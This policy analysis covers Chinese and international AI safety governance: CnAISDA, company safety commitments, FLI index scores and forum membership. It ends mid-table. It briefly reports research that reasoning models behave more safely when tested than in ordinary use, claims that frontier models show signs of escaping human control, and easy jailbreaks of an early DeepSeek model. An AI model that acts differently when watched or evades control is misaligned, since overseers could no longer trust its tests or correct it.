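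The association describes itself differently in English and Chinese. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese name. The English version of its founding document calls for efforts to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds. This may be a loose translation, but governments had promised to work on thresholds in Seoul, in a text China did not sign. A foreign official who read only the English version could therefore think China had moved further than it had.

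Singer and colleagues identified several obstacles to working with the association, most of them American. The Trump administration preferred to talk about AI's opportunities, and the future of the American safety institute was uncertain. Members of Congress had proposed restricting AI research with China. The Beijing Academy was on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American exports require a licence. The outlook was better in Britain, whose institute had already contacted Chinese organisations, and in Singapore, which had worked with the Beijing Academy on searching models for weaknesses.

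A foreign institute that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA can't be sure which Chinese ministry, if any, will act on it. Fu says the government supported the association's creation, but nobody has said publicly which department did.

### How independent the scientists are

Nobody has published a record of which Chinese participants needed permission to travel to these meetings. The signatory lists are only weak evidence of travel controls. People from Chinese institutions made up about half the signatories in Beijing and Shanghai, a third in Venice and a fifth at Ditchley Park. Travel controls could explain that pattern, but so could hosts inviting people from nearby. If there were any controls, they did not stop Yao, Zeng or Fu from signing in Europe.

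The lists don't record party membership either, and it would be a poor measure of independence because the Communist Party has around 100 million members, many of whom joined for their careers. The way universities are run matters more. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. A Tsinghua professor therefore works under a president whom the party can replace.

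Chinese scientists can clearly discuss human extinction in public. At a state-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said of powerful AI that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Political comments are riskier, even when they are favorable to communism. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his blog that AI might lead to communism and much better living standards, then broke off because he feared the censors (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). In the same post he wrote freely that he distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI and felt trapped in an arms race.

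Chinese scientists abroad probably make similar calculations. None of the Beijing red lines concerns government use of AI to watch or censor citizens. The omission may be self-censorship, but the meetings were about extreme risks, and many Western experts on those risks also treat surveillance as a separate subject. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody publishes what participants decided not to raise.

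Fu, unlike the professors, spent her career speaking for the government. At the association's launch, she argued that open-source models are safer than closed ones because more people can find their faults. This put her at odds with Bengio, who has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could be catastrophic. It also suited Chinese companies, which lead in open-source AI. Her argument is respectable, and many independent researchers share it, but a foreign participant would be wise to ask whether she would have been free to argue the opposite.

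The scientists' signatures are still some evidence of what they believe. Yao has said much the same about extinction to Chinese and foreign audiences, which is better evidence of sincerity than a statement made only to foreigners. A lack of independence matters more when an expert vouches for a Chinese laboratory or tells foreigners what the government intends.

### Influence or coincidence?

Chinese experts have ways to reach policymakers. Scientists' ideas help shape policy in China, which does not all come from Xi, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body that published ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi's government used almost the same words after his talks with Trump in 2026.

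"Human control" appeared in Chinese policy two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogues cannot have introduced it. The phrase is also so obvious that the similarity between Xue's and Xi's wording is weak evidence that Xue influenced Xi.

An April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, is slightly better evidence. The readout mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The session came two months after the association's launch, and Singer and colleagues think its founders "may" be influencing the leadership. Singer convenes track two dialogues himself, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's Carnegie notice of the Safety Report (2026), so he has a professional interest in the value of such contacts.

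A November 2026 essay in the party journal *Qiushi*, published under the name Qing Yuan, lists deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and faster military decisions as risks of AI. It then warns of something "more alarming", that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers, however, interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

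The *Qiushi* website published the passage again eleven days later in a shorter article, which shows that its inclusion was deliberate. The passage is similar to what the scientists wrote in Shanghai in 2025, when they warned that some models already undermine human control.

The proposals, however, are much less similar:

| Question | IDAIS statements | *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|
| What should the red lines forbid? | Specific abilities, such as self-copying | "Uncrossable" red lines, with no examples |
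| Who checks? | Governments at home, with an international body | No outside inspection |
| Should rules be the same everywhere? | Global red lines | Each state chooses a model that fits its conditions |
| Where should cooperation start? | With catastrophic risks | With weather warnings, public health and disaster relief |

The last row shows the largest disagreement. The Venice group wanted rival states to cooperate on AI safety despite their other disputes. The *Qiushi* article recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects and build trust gradually. That might take years, and it postpones work on the danger the article has just called the most alarming. The article's main domestic remedy, a system of monitoring, warning and emergency response, repeats the Politburo's formula from 2025.

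The author complains that countries have no common rules for reporting flaws in AI models, and that this delayed the response to several incidents in 2026. The Venice scientists had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, but anyone dealing with those incidents would probably have seen the need for it without reading their statement.

News from abroad may also explain the essay's alarm. In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic researchers about extinction drew attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Another Straits Times article reported that Beijing dismissed such talk as "fearmongering" at the time. Two months later, a party journal printed a similar warning. The Chinese scientists had been giving such warnings for years, so their arguments alone don't explain why the journal printed one in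 November, though they may have made the idea respectable enough to print.

The Chinese government can also influence what scientists say. In October 2026 Xue wrote that global AI governance had moved from forming a consensus to building institutions. This is a reasonable description, since the UN Dialogue first met that year, but it also suits the Chinese government, which had just founded its own organisation.

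The association is the best evidence that the scientists had an effect. After Britain and the United States created safety institutes, the scientists argued for a Chinese one and won government support for a version of it. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing mainly wanted a seat in international discussions, so even this support may have had more to do with diplomacy than with fear of AI. Clearer evidence would be a Chinese rule that adopts a specific and burdensome demand from the scientists, such as making developers prove before release that a model cannot copy itself.

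## Safety commitments by Chinese AI companies

China does not seem to have such a rule yet, but several Chinese developers have made voluntary promises about frontier risks. These promises are easier to check than most texts governments endorse, because one set required each company to publish a specific document by a deadline.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Zhipu, which now also uses the name Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are separate from the summit's ministerial statement, which China did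 not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Under the commitments, a company has to:

1. assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and give specific examples;
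3. explain how it will keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. not develop or release the model at all if nothing can keep the risk below them.

Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and a company could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them. But anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

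MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the commitments' drafters had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and that those that did not sign may still have been interested.

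### The Chinese version

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the signing, and the ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the text. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and all three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, but not Moonshot, another leading developer. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*.

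Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because some of the wording is identical. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024).

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company defines |
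| Response to a dangerous model | No development or release if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | A process for handling risks, but no promise to stop |
| Testing | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before each release or update, with priority for general abilities and uses such as healthcare and finance |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named safety leader and a specialised team |
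| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures and the model's limitations, with no deadline |
| Data | No specific promise on training data or user privacy | Protection against tampering with training data; encryption of operational data |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of unreleased models, including from insiders | Simulated attacks on the company's systems and an emergency plan |
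| Open-source models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The most important difference is what a company has promised to do after a bad test result. If a Seoul signatory finds that its new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and that none of its safeguards work, it has promised not to release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to have a team and a procedure, so it could release the model without breaking its word. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

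The Chinese commitments are more specific on other subjects, such as open-source models, which the Seoul text leaves out even though Meta and Mistral were releasing them too. The Chinese commitments may also matter more than their voluntary status suggests. According to Singer, the same alliance produced recommendations and a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

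In July 2025, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, launched an expanded version of the 2024 commitments in Shanghai. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted both language versions. The new text adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". But it omits the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which companies were to assess in AI agents and robots under the 2024 text, and refers only to misuse. The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that same week were most worried about losing control of a model.

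*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. The reprinted announcement partly supports the reader, since it lists the research bodies that launched the text but no company that signed it. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company has lost interest in safety.

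### What Chinese companies have published

In July 2025, eighteen companies disclosed how they were carrying out the 2024 commitments. CAICT counts 43 examples on the alliance's website, including the structure of safety teams, methods for attacking their own models to find faults, and emergency procedures. This averages fewer than three examples per company, for a text with six commitments. CAICT writes that outside testing could in future confirm that these self-reported disclosures are true and that the measures work, which suggests that nobody had systematically checked them.

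None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues. Zhipu had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is an unusually clear broken promise, because Zhipu only had to publish a document and outsiders can see that it hasn't.

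Chinese AI companies have had a domestic example to copy since July 2025, when the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. The two organizations also assessed the risks of Chinese and foreign models, partly with testing software from the British safety institute. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step but consider Chinese work on such tests far less mature than American and British work.

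The Future of Life Institute's index is the most complete comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute's staff use public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best, and the institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The experts receive a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices.

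The table gives overall scores from the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The three grades on the right are from the July 2026 edition.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
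| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Zhipu (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI (US) | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral (France) | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess in this area. They gave more favorable ratings on current harms, which rely heavily on standard tests of how models behave. Zhipu and Alibaba scored above Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms, and one reviewer credited Alibaba with disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. Some Chinese models therefore seem to behave better than their makers' limited safety documentation would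 suggest.

Part of DeepSeek's fall may come from the method, because the experts can choose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute added two new ones in July, on military use and major incidents. The experts also marked down American companies over lawsuits and news reports about harm to users. Chinese courts and newspapers may bring fewer such cases to light, which would inflate Chinese companies' grades. The index does not cover Moonshot.

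Zhipu is the most forthcoming of the three Chinese companies. It answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. No leader of any other company in the index signed it. This makes it harder to attribute Zhipu's lack of a framework to indifference, and it shows that a chief executive's sincere concern about safety does not guarantee that the company will produce one.

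### Western companies' record

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as Zhipu and, like Zhipu, had not published a framework by June 2026. Mistral is based in a democracy with a free press, and it ranks last in the index. Zhipu could therefore have missed the deadline for reasons other than a closed political system. xAI and Mistral also did not answer the 2026 survey.

The five companies in the index with published frameworks are all American or American-owned. However, the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on how they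 behave.

The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so revising a framework does not automatically break them. But the most important commitment, not to release a model that is too dangerous, has no exception for what competitors do. A company that adds such an exception is moving away from that commitment.

Still, these retreats are public because the companies had published their commitments. Critics could compare Anthropic's old framework with the new one and complain. Nobody can make that comparison for Zhipu, so publishing a framework has some value even if Anthropic's promises are less firm than they were.

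Law may explain part of the gap. The Future of Life Institute notes that American companies expanded their frameworks as compliance deadlines in the EU and American states approached. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites Chinese participants at the 2026 World AI Conference who said that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety tests. That is plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, but a company can write down what it would do with a dangerous model without advanced chips.

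### What companies must file with the regulator

Chinese developers must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public. They must also label what their models produce, both visibly and in hidden data. By the end of August 2025, companies had filed 538 services and registered another 263 applications or features, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025). Registration is a lighter procedure for products built on an already filed model.

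China's 2023 rules also require a provider that discovers unlawful content to remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting requirement concerns the control of information and is not directly tied to catastrophic accidents. The rule clearly covers a chatbot that insults the Communist Party, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that copies itself to another server.

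Chinese officials take enforcement of AI rules seriously. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, they acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to a summary by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). They looked for weak content filters, tampered training data, missing labels and models that had not been filed with regulators. According to the same summary, MiniMax blocked users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, and Alibaba improved its keyword filters. Blocking malware is safety in the sense that foreign experts use, but keyword filters can stop a recipe for explosives or an article about a protest, depending on which words are listed.

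A version of DeepSeek-R1 that Huawei retrained shows how companies combine political censorship with other safety measures. According to Business Today (2025), Huawei said the model almost always avoided politically sensitive subjects in ordinary use, but succeeded only about 40% of the time when users disguised their requests. The model also blocked toxic speech and encouragement of crime, and Huawei gave it a single overall security score of 83%. A foreign buyer can't tell from that score how well the model resists misuse by terrorists and how well it avoids discussing Tiananmen Square.

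According to Asia Society, Chinese regulators still focus on information security and political content, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. If so, a company that spends its safety budget on what the regulator checks will have good content filters but few tests for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

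The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework says more about catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but it is not binding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal requirements.

The public sees little of what the authorities learn. Security assessments go to the regulator, and the published totals of filed services don't show how any model performed. CAICT discloses slightly more about its own tests. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine medium risk, three low and one controllable. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety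 in China #24* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The institutes deserve credit for publishing findings that are uncomfortable for Chinese developers, but customers and foreign governments can't do much with them without knowing which models failed.

The political system matters more here than it did for the missed deadline, because Chinese journalists are less free to expose a failed test. American companies also hide a great deal, and most don't publish the full instructions they give their models.

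### What outsiders can check for themselves

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models, so outsiders can run and test these models.

If Zhipu claims that a new open-weight model refuses to help people make nerve gas, a laboratory in London can download the weights, ask thousands of dangerous questions in different ways and publish the answers. It can also retrain the model to see how easily the refusals disappear, and another laboratory can repeat the work on the same model. Researchers found it easy to get round the safeguards of an early DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine, according to Singer. Laboratories could use the same methods to check the American complaint that Chinese models distilled from American ones have fewer safeguards.

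Concordia AI runs such checks regularly. Its results for early 2026, announced in its *AI Safety in China*, show that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A Beijing-based organisation can evidently publish unwelcome findings about AI models, at least on this subject.

An outsider can't tell from the weights which tests the company ran before release, what it found or whether anyone inside objected. An outsider also can't use them to learn about more powerful models that the company uses internally and has not released, whether the named safety leader has ever stopped a launch, or whether the company reported an accident to the regulator.

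Tests of the model itself can also mislead. CAICT cites research in which strong reasoning models behaved more safely when tested than in ordinary use. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a single dangerous answer proves that the model can give it. A model may also behave differently on the company's website than when downloaded, because the company can add filters to the website version.

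A company with a closed model can promise to switch it off if someone discovers a serious danger. DeepSeek can't do the same after releasing a model's weights, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It therefore has to find the danger before release, when outsiders can see least. In the Chinese commitments, companies promise only "appropriate" measures at that stage.

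American companies with closed models often publish a long safety framework and a report on their own tests, but outsiders can examine the models only on the companies' terms. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company arranges a truly independent review of its safety tests, and the institute has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful. If Zhipu published the framework it promised, with specific thresholds, outsiders could test its downloadable models against those thresholds without relying on the company's word.

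## Russia, the Gulf monarchies and the forums for like-minded states

The United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, belongs to a group that supports the G7's work on AI, and two of its companies signed the Seoul safety commitments on the same day as Zhipu. Saudi Arabia has the same Freedom House score as China, 9 out of 100, but in February 2026 it joined a partnership whose founders had appealed to "our shared democratic values". Russia scores 12 and belongs to neither the group nor the partnership. Openness alone can't explain these differences in membership, but the forums' requirements for members may help.

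### How four forums word their membership tests

The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. The seven governments agreed on voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. One provision of both is that developers should not build systems that undermine democratic values. Since February 2025, companies have been able to describe on the OECD's website how they follow the code.

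Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which started in May 2024. A report carried by Nordot (2024) described it as a framework of "like-minded nations", but the stated condition for membership is looser. According to *Supporters* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, members support "the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists 57 countries and the EU as members as of October 2025. Freedom House has rated at least seven of them Not Free for years: Brunei, Cambodia, Egypt, Laos, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

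These governments are also active in the group. Cambodia's minister gave one of the two ministerial keynotes at its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, and Laos sent a minister, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The group's voluntary plan for the following year lists Egypt's communications ministry among the leaders of work on AI governance and transparency (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

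The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has a stricter test, which has changed since the partnership began. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised to support AI consistent with human rights and their "shared democratic values". GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now gives three conditions for a new member:

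1. It adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI and so commits itself to the "shared values" there.
2. It plays an active part in advancing responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad.
3. It can nominate experts who know enough to contribute.

A new member also pays €20,000 a year, and the existing members have to admit it by consensus. The membership conditions no longer contain the word "democratic", although the OECD's recommendation still calls for respect for democratic values.

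GPAI has 46 member countries, of which Saudi Arabia and Türkiye have long been rated Not Free. Türkiye was already a member when GPAI merged with the OECD. Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, which required the agreement of every member. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the ministers who welcomed Saudi Arabia called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective.

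The third forum is a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Despite the convention's title, the rules on who may sign reflect history more than values. It is open to the Council's members, the EU and eleven non-member states that helped draft the text, including Japan and the United States. Any other state must wait until the convention is in force and then obtain the unanimous consent of the parties (Council of Europe, 2025).

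Azerbaijan and Türkiye, which Freedom House rates Not Free, can sign the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence whenever they like because they are Council members, while Brazil and South Africa, which it rates Free, cannot. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists only one, by the EU in May 2026. Twenty countries have signed but not ratified it, and none of them is a state that Freedom House has long rated Not Free.

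The fourth forum links government institutes that study and test AI. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), the network's founding statement, calls the members "technical organisations" and says they will engage countries at all levels of development. It sets no political condition. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was more open about the politics when she spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners" (*U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

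The network's members were chosen partly on non-technical grounds. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement on safety science, on which the network was built, but Kenya got the last place. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in 2026 they finished their first guidance on how outside evaluators should test models. Chinese testers can read the published guidance, but they miss the joint tests and any results the institutes share privately.

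| Forum | Stated test | Members | Members long rated Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima friends group | Support for "the spirit" of the process | 57 countries and the EU in October 2025; 66 members by March 2026 | Brunei, Cambodia, Egypt, Laos, Türkiye, UAE and Vietnam (October 2025) |
| GPAI | OECD principles, responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and experts | 46 countries and the EU | Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
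| Council of Europe convention | Council membership, a part in the drafting, or a unanimous invitation | 20 countries and the EU have signed | None |
| Network of institutes | No political test in its founding statement | 9 countries and the EU | None |

Closed states are most common in the friends group, which requires the least of its members, and are absent from the treaty and the testing network. Open governments may be more selective about members when a forum involves legal duties or sensitive information. But closed governments may also stay out of a human rights treaty by choice, and many states have no testing institute that could join the network.

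### Russia before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia is an unusually good test case because other states changed their treatment of it more abruptly than its political system changed. The other members of the G8 (now the G7) suspended Russia in 2014 for annexing Crimea. The Council of Europe, which Russia had joined in 1996, expelled it in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The OECD ended Russia's membership application in the same few weeks. Freedom House had rated Russia Not Free since the mid-2000s, but for years none of these bodies ended its relationship with Russia.

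The organisers of the military AI summits also left Russia out of the first two meetings because of its invasion of Ukraine. If the Council of Europe had not expelled Russia, Russia could have signed the AI convention by right, as Azerbaijan can.

Closed politics is still relevant. Repression in Russia worsened over the same years, and a president who faced real elections and a free press might not have started the war. But other governments reacted to the war rather than to the repression, a good deal of which they had tolerated before it.

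Russia is missing from the lists of governments that endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Ukraine attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, according to *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2023). A Russian delegation would have made that very awkward. By February 2026, however, both countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the list of supporters published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

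In an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, Anton Tamarovich of HSE University in Moscow sees some value in the declaration because it created a "rather tentative" platform on which China, Russia and the United States came together for the first time. He also acknowledges the limits of the text, which provides no money, sets no binding standards and includes no mechanism for sharing computing power.

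Leaving Russia out has probably done little harm to the forums' work on civilian AI. Tamarovich puts the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at about 90%, so Russia can have only a small part of the rest. China's absence would leave a much larger gap in a rule on testing frontier models than Russia's would. Russia matters far more to military AI, because it is fighting a major war with drones and has used its seat in the talks on autonomous weapons to delay them.

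The benefit of excluding Russia is harder to measure. The summits avoided the kind of procedural dispute that Russia started in those talks, and the hosts avoided a public quarrel with Ukraine. Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but the text contained almost nothing for it to object to, so the endorsement doesn't show that its presence would have been harmless at earlier summits.

Russia has meanwhile sought partners elsewhere. Its AI Alliance Network brings together academic centres, trade associations and technology groups. By its second meeting, in Moscow in November 2025, it had 28 organisations from 21 countries, according to Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* (2025). Eleven had joined that year, from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. A few months later, the Hiroshima process had 38 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft,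 OpenAI and Anthropic. The Russian network is a way to keep up professional contacts, but so far it looks like a poor substitute for taking part in talks between governments.

BRICS, a group of large developing and emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, gives Russia more weight. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that put the UN at the centre and stressed national sovereignty. But Russia can't easily turn BRICS into a bloc against the G7. Of the other members, who number at most ten, Egypt, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates also belong to the Hiroshima friends group, and Russia would first have to persuade those four to leave it.

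Russia also signed the agreement for China's organisation in Shanghai, where it is one of dozens of members. Tamarovich thinks a universal consensus is unachievable, so he recommends coalitions of countries that harmonise technical standards and share experience. This is sensible advice for a country with little influence over the leading models, though in most such coalitions Russia would adopt standards set by others.

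### The Gulf monarchies: chips, seats and prisoners

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, so on paper they have accepted more about frontier risks than China has. But neither has a record of building the most capable models, and it is easier for a government to accept thresholds that its companies are unlikely to reach soon.

The Emirates joined the Hiroshima friends group in May 2024 and was then its only Arab member, Arab News Japan reported. Saudi Arabia was not on the group's October 2025 member list, but it was the first Arab country to join GPAI. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, said membership would help extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). He added that the kingdom had submitted more than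 60 policies to the OECD's policy database, the third-highest number in the world.

The United States has given the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to advanced AI chips, which is more valuable than a seat in a forum. In May 2025, while Donald Trump was visiting the Gulf, the American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These are more advanced than the H200, the best chip China can buy under licence. Saudi Arabia and China have the same Freedom House score, so how free their citizens are can't explain why the United States treats them differently.

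American officials worried about G42's links with China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. It had to choose between the United States and China in the technology dispute, but the investment was not conditional on elections in Abu Dhabi.

There is a reasonable case for this. An American-built data centre under American security conditions gives Washington some control over where the chips go, which it would lose if the Gulf states bought from China. A government that wants to keep receiving chips also has a reason to honour its promises, at least those the supplier cares about.

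Human rights groups object that such partnerships overlook the jailing of people for what they write online. In 2022 a Saudi appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison over her tweets. Courts later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. When Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, Amnesty International and other groups called on the authorities to free people jailed for online speech. In the Emirates, the campaigner Ahmed Mansoor has been in prison since 2017, largely for his posts about human rights. Before his imprisonment, someone tried to put spyware on his phone.

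These cases bear directly on GPAI's second condition. A government can submit 60 policies and still imprison someone for criticising one of them, and AI would make it easier to find critics among millions of posts. The existing members may have decided that Saudi Arabia was advancing responsible AI in other ways, or that it would improve as a member. The OECD says that members must "meet and sustain" the conditions, so the existing members could in principle hold Saudi Arabia to this one, although that would be awkward after admitting it with the record it had.

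### Vietnam, a friend of both camps

Vietnam's inclusion is harder to explain by political values, because it is a one-party communist state, like China. Japan invited it to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where the leaders launched the AI process. Kim and Yamaguchi, in *Guest nations at the G-7 reflect outreach to developing countries*, cite analysts who thought that Japan's prime minister wanted the guests' help in standing up to China's assertiveness and Russia's invasion. Vietnam was an obvious guest because it has its own maritime dispute with China.

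It joined the friends group in December 2024, according to the Japanese ministry's *News & Updates*, and signed the agreement for China's AI organisation in July 2026. However, it is not on India's list of New Delhi endorsers, and no one has published a reason.

Kazakhstan is also trying to work with several powers at once. It has signed the Shanghai agreement and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Japan's AI partnership with Central Asia includes closer cooperation through the Hiroshima process, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Asia Times reported that in 2025 the Central Asian leaders held separate summits with the EU, China, Russia and Japan. A middle-sized country between several powers has good reason to accept training and investment from all of them.

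These two are not exceptional. Eight countries on the October 2025 friends list signed the Shanghai agreement the following July: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes. China's organisation and the G7's friends are therefore much less like rival camps than their speeches suggest.

### Openness or alignment?

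The table compares five closed states from the opening list of ratings. The friends group column uses the October 2025 list, and the Shanghai column covers signatures through July 2026.

| State | Freedom House score | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima friends group | GPAI | Shanghai agreement |
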